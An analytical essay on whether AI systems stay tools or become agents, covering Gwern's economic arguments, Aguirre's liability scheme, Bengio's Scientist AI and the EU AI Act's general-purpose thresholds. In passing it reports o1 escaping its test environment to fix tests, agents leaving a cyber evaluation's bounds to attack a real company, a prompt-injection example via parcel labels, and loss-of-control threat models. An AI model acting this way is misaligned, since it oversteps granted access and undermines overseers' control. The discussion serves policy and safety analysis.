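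Critics answered that explaining a plan is harder than it sounds. Deep Blue chose each chess move by searching through an enormous number of positions, and nobody could read a full record of that search. A program therefore has to select what to tell the user, and if it does so based on how the explanation will affect the user, it is already influencing events. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, cites a similar warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a summary might omit an important drawback or present a plan in the most attractive light.

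A tool's best advice might be to use it as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a good plan makes the best use of the owner's resources, including the AI itself. If a port manager asked for the cheapest way to unload ships, the tool might correctly recommend connecting itself to the cranes. The manager could refuse, but would then give up the savings.

### The pressure to remove people

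Those savings are the basis of Gwern's first argument. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to analyse a case and a person takes one minute to approve its recommendation. Removing the person shortens the process from ten minutes to nine. If a better AI needs only one second, removing the person shortens it from 61 seconds to one. More generally, if human review takes up a share $h$ of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most

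$$\frac{1}{h}$$

times as fast. This is a form of Amdahl's law, a rule about the limits of speeding up one part of a process. Gwern applies it to high-speed share trading, where a human overseer who accounts for half the delay prevents the system from ever running more than twice as fast.

Human review can also lose its value. In "advanced chess", where people played with help from computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, even mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

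Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools because they can influence what they learn. An AI that chooses its next experiment can focus on what it finds hardest to predict, while one that receives a fixed set of results may learn little from most of them. An agent can also match a tool by declining to act, so Gwern argues that the best agent should never do worse than the best tool. This assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. The argument also doesn't address whether people should accept the extra risk for better performance. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents.

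The history of language models fits parts of both accounts. They first reached the public largely as tools that answered questions, much as Karnofsky had expected. Companies then began turning them into agents, and Aguirre notes that a "wrapper" of surrounding software can be enough for this. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate the calculation from the action, but that separation also makes it easy for someone else to add the action later.

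*Aren't AIs just tools?* makes the stronger claim that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not the developers intend it. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. The incident shows that a model can take steps nobody asked for, but it is weak evidence that training models to be more effective always produces this behaviour.

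### Where Aguirre locates the danger

Aguirre sees the most acute risk in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (by which he means skill at cognitive tasks). He argues that only humans currently have all three, and that a machine with all three at or above the level of top experts could replace people entirely and would be very hard to control.

He therefore proposes strict liability for the developer of a system with all three properties, so the developer would have to pay for any harm even if nobody could show that it had been careless. A system that lacked one of the properties could qualify for a "safe harbor" with lighter rules.

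| System | Property it lacks | Aguirre's proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Generality | Existing regulation, but no enhanced liability |
| Capable but limited personal assistant | High intelligence | Lower liability |
| Highly capable system that mostly just answers questions | Autonomy | Ordinary liability, which depends on fault |
| Full AGI | None | Strict liability, with criminal liability for individuals in some cases |

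He would also cap the computation used for any model, starting at $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations. He wants the threat of liability to discourage companies from building full AGI until they can show that it is safe, and to make narrower or more passive systems more attractive commercially.

This test is better targeted than a test of generality alone, but the three properties are hard to separate. Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that pushing hard on one tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. GPT-6 Astra, for example, waits for questions in a chat window, but researchers turned it into a robot controller by connecting it to a harness, without changing its weights.

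A developer could therefore sell a passive model and claim the safe harbor, while a customer added the autonomy. Aguirre's proposal partly addresses this by making liability "joint and several", so everyone responsible for a harmful system shares the liability and must settle who pays what. But a court would still have to decide whether a company that sold a question-answering model was responsible for an agent that someone else built with it.

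### Bengio's Scientist AI

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a more thorough way to remove autonomy. Their design, Scientist AI, has one part that generates theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. It would have no goals of its own and would answer in probabilities. It would try to work out what is true, whereas Karnofsky's tool would start by looking for the best action.

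It would also consider several theories at once. Suppose someone asks whether a change to an electricity grid would cause a blackout. One theory, with a 90% probability of being right, puts the risk at 1%. Another, with a 10% probability, puts it at 60%. The combined estimate is

$$0.9\times 1\%+0.1\times 60\%=6.9\%$$

A system that used only the likelier theory would report 1% and miss most of the danger.

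Bengio and his colleagues suggest using such a system to help human scientists and to check the actions of AI agents. If an agent proposed the change to the grid and the operators had set a limit of 2%, the check would block it. Part of Gwern's economic argument doesn't apply to this second use, because a company could add the check and keep its agents. But the check would take time, and the system would have to predict the effects of an action at least as well as the agent that proposed it.

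The design also wouldn't stop users from building an agent around it. Someone could ask it which of ten actions was most likely to raise a company's profits, and have a simple program carry out that action and repeat the question. Still, a working Scientist AI would be an important example for the debate about generality, because it could have knowledge of every field and still be much less able to cause harm by itself than a narrower system with permission to act.

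### How much generality different threats require

Some catastrophes would require an AI that could do many different things, while others would require very little breadth. The table orders them roughly by how much breadth the AI itself would need, because people might supply the rest.

| Threat | Generality required | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control to a system that plans across domains | High | The system would have to obtain resources, deal with people and recover when its plans failed |
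| Extreme concentration of power through automation | High overall | The owner would have to automate many kinds of work, though a collection of narrow systems might do it |
| Large-scale cyberattack | Moderate | The work varies a great deal, but most of it takes place in software |
| Mass impersonation and manipulation | Moderate | The system would need language and some understanding of people |
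| Misuse of a biological design tool | Low | The tool could supply one missing piece of expertise while people did everything else |
| Misuse of autonomous weapons | Low | Recognising a target and steering towards it might be enough |

A simplified calculation shows why human help matters so much. Suppose a plan requires five kinds of work, all of which have to succeed. An AI with a 90% chance of success at four of them and none at the fifth has no chance of completing the plan alone. If a person can do the fifth part with the same reliability, the chance rises to

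$$0.9^5\approx 59\%$$

Loss of control therefore depends much more on generality than misuse does. A system acting against everyone's wishes would have to do all five kinds of work itself, or persuade or pay someone to help. It would also have to be reliable. Aguirre notes that a 20-step task requires about 97% reliability at each step to succeed half the time.

A general model can still make misuse worse by supplying several of the things an attacker lacks. Aguirre points out that someone who wanted a chemical weapon could in principle hire a team of chemists, but would need a lot of money and chemists willing to take part. An obedient AI with the same knowledge would remove both obstacles. A narrow tool mainly helps people who already have the other skills they need, whereas a general one could increase the number of people able to attempt an attack.

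Breadth therefore indicates how many kinds of harm evaluators need to check for and how much a system could do without human help. It is a poor guide to how much damage the system could do in any one field. For this reason, Aguirre says that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules than its breadth would suggest, even if it is narrow and passive.

### Unplanned abilities and narrow jobs

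Developers who add skills one at a time know what to test, but a general model can acquire skills they did not plan. Aguirre's example is GPT-4, whose developers trained it to generate text and found that it could do many things they had not predicted or intended. Robot control may be a more recent case. GPT-5.5 almost always failed on the RoboDojo benchmark and Astra did much better, although nobody had tuned either model for it.

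OpenAI has not disclosed enough about Astra's training to establish that the improvement was accidental. But outsiders discovered how well the model could control a robot arm only by trying it. A developer that tested a new model only in the fields it had set out to improve might likewise release a model with a dangerous skill without knowing it. It is safer to repeat all dangerous-capability tests for each major model, including those its predecessor failed completely.

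A general model also keeps its other abilities when a company gives it a narrow job. Suppose a warehouse sorts parcels using a specialist vision model that outlines them in a camera image and a frontier model that reads the labels and directs a robot arm. If someone prints an instruction on a label, the frontier model might follow it, while the vision model can only outline it. If the harness also lets the frontier model send emails or run code, the instruction could lead it to take actions unrelated to sorting.

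METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had left the bounds of a cyber evaluation and attacked a real company. Describing a system's job doesn't limit what it can do. To make a general agent as safe as a narrow system, an operator has to restrict the functions it can call, the networks it can reach and the data it can read. Its safety then depends on those restrictions working, whereas a vision model that can't write code needs no restriction to stop it from doing so.

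Using a general model for a narrow job is still often reasonable. If a model's only function is to move a gripper slowly inside a cage, it can do little harm, however well it writes software. The owner's safety assessment should cover everything the model can do with the access it has, and what would happen if a restriction failed.

### Robots that gain abilities through software

The number of systems a general model can operate may also grow very quickly. Phillip Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, compares a language model that controls a robot to a puppeteer. Most robots now run onboard software that engineers have customised for their type. Making a robot more intelligent takes deliberate and often substantial work, so new abilities spread slowly.

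A model in the cloud could change this. Engineers would have to let it read a robot's sensors and send commands to the robot's motors, but the robot might not need new parts or a new chip. Isola argues that every robot with an internet connection could then become a tool for models such as Fable and Astra. A software update could give some intelligence to a device that has none, and the device could improve whenever the model did.

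Isola writes that robots controlled by language models still perform far worse than dedicated systems because they respond slowly and their reliability is doubtful. The tests of Astra support this, since it spent far more time computing than moving, and some of its commands to real robot arms damaged equipment. A robot this slow would work poorly as a weapon or in a burglary, but speed would matter less for opening a valve or unlocking a door.

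Isola expects engineers to overcome these limits. If they do, the main change for catastrophic risk would be that more machines could fail together. Suppose 100 companies each supply the software for 1,000 robots. An error in one company's software affects 1% of the robots. If all 100,000 robots use the same cloud model instead, one faulty update or stolen password could affect every one of them. Isola warns that the connection between model and robot could be vulnerable to hacking, and Gwern lists the hacking of a whole drone fleet among the fears that might slow the adoption of agents.

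Inspectors would also find it harder to keep their assessments up to date. An inspector who approved a delivery robot in January, when it could only follow a marked route, might have to assess a very different machine in June, even though its hardware hadn't changed. Manufacturers can reduce this risk by requiring the owner's permission for new abilities and by building limits on speed and force into the robot itself, where a cloud model can't change them.

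### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. It is much easier to meet than most definitions of AGI because it doesn't compare the model with people or require it to learn new tasks.

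Because this definition contains no numbers, companies needed a simpler way to tell whether it covered their models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply an indicative criterion with two parts:

- Training the model took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are additions or multiplications of numbers.
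- The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The Commission chose $10^{23}$ because that amount of computation is typical for training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. It calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality. A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a smaller model may qualify if it can do an exceptionally broad range of them.

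In most of the Commission's examples of excluded models, the hypothetical model is trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP, ten times the threshold. The Commission excludes a model that only plays chess or video games, or only models the weather, because it produces none of the listed outputs. A model that only transcribes speech meets both parts of the criterion, since its output is text, but the Commission excludes it because transcription is a narrow set of tasks.

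According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the Act, a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must also evaluate it, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer can contest that classification. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

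The criterion gives varied results for the kinds of system that blur the line. Suppose companies sold each of these in the EU:

| System | Training computation | Relevant output | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| NitroGen, which plays games with a virtual gamepad | Not decisive | None | Not general-purpose |
| SIMA 2, which plays games and is built on Gemini | Probably above $10^{23}$ FLOP, including the original model | Text | General-purpose, unless its other abilities have become too weak |
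| A vision-language-action model (VLA) | Depends on the original model | Movements, and sometimes text | Uncertain |
| GPT-6 Astra controlling a robot | Almost certainly above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Text | General-purpose, probably with systemic risk |

NitroGen learned from more than 1,000 games, but the guidelines treat chess and video games as one narrow set of tasks. SIMA 2 might look much the same to someone watching it play, but it can also answer questions and write code. The criterion separates the two sensibly, because SIMA 2 has more abilities outside games that someone could misuse.

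VLAs are harder to classify. A company may train a general-purpose model on robot recordings until it produces only movements. The model then has none of the outputs listed in the definition, although it may handle a wide range of physical tasks. Another company may keep text and images in the training data, which preserves the model's language skills and could keep it inside the definition. Two VLAs that do the same chores might therefore be classified differently because their developers trained them differently.

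According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the original took $9\times10^{23}$ FLOP to train, a robotics company could use up to $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP to add thousands of physical skills without taking on any of those duties. The original developer's documents would still describe a model that had never controlled a robot.

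Adding a robot does not change Astra's basic classification, because the criterion applies to the model, not the equipment around it. OpenAI might still have to consider robots when it assesses systemic risks, because that duty extends to how people use the model. The Commission can also designate a model below $10^{25}$ FLOP as a systemic risk, and the Act's criteria for doing so include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

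The criterion is least suited to narrow threats. Aguirre says that GPT-4 took about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP to train and AlphaFold one 100,000th as much. That is about $2\times10^{20}$ FLOP, or one 500th of the threshold for general-purpose models. AlphaFold is not a weapon, but it suggests that a dangerous biological design tool could take far too little computation to train to meet the computation test. Such a tool would probably fail the output test too, since protein designs are neither language nor pictures.

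### Keeping the line as a policy choice

A fixed rule can be useful even when the boundary it marks is vague. People mature gradually, but a voting age of 18 is easier to apply fairly than an interview with every teenager. The Commission counted computation for a similar reason. It wanted a condition that companies could check easily, and a developer can estimate computation before training is finished. Tests of ability would measure generality more directly, but different measures of generality can rank the same systems in different orders.

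A line in law can also influence what companies build. Under Aguirre's scheme, a firm choosing between a passive medical adviser and an autonomous general agent would face less liability for the adviser. If enough firms chose the safer design, more AI systems would be clearly narrow or clearly passive, and regulators would have fewer borderline cases to decide. Gwern's argument about competition makes such a rule more important, because without one the faster system usually has the advantage.

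Fixed thresholds become outdated, however. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of frontier models, then after three years developers could match a model that once took $10^{25}$ FLOP with

$$\frac{10^{25}}{2.5^3}=6.4\times10^{23}$$

A model's training compute, measured in FLOP, can fall well below the level at which systemic risk is presumed. Developers could also stop training just short of a threshold. Regulators would have to either lower the threshold regularly, which would bring more small companies under the rules, or rely more on tests of what a model can do.

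The case for keeping the line is therefore strongest when regulators use it to decide how widely to look for danger. A general-purpose model needs tests in many fields, including ones its developer didn't plan for, but requiring the same tests for a speech transcriber would be wasteful. Legislators can write separate rules for narrow tools in fields such as virology and for any system that acts without human approval. Under such rules, a company that persuaded a regulator that its virology model was narrow would avoid the broad tests, but it would still have to show that people couldn't use the model to design a pathogen.
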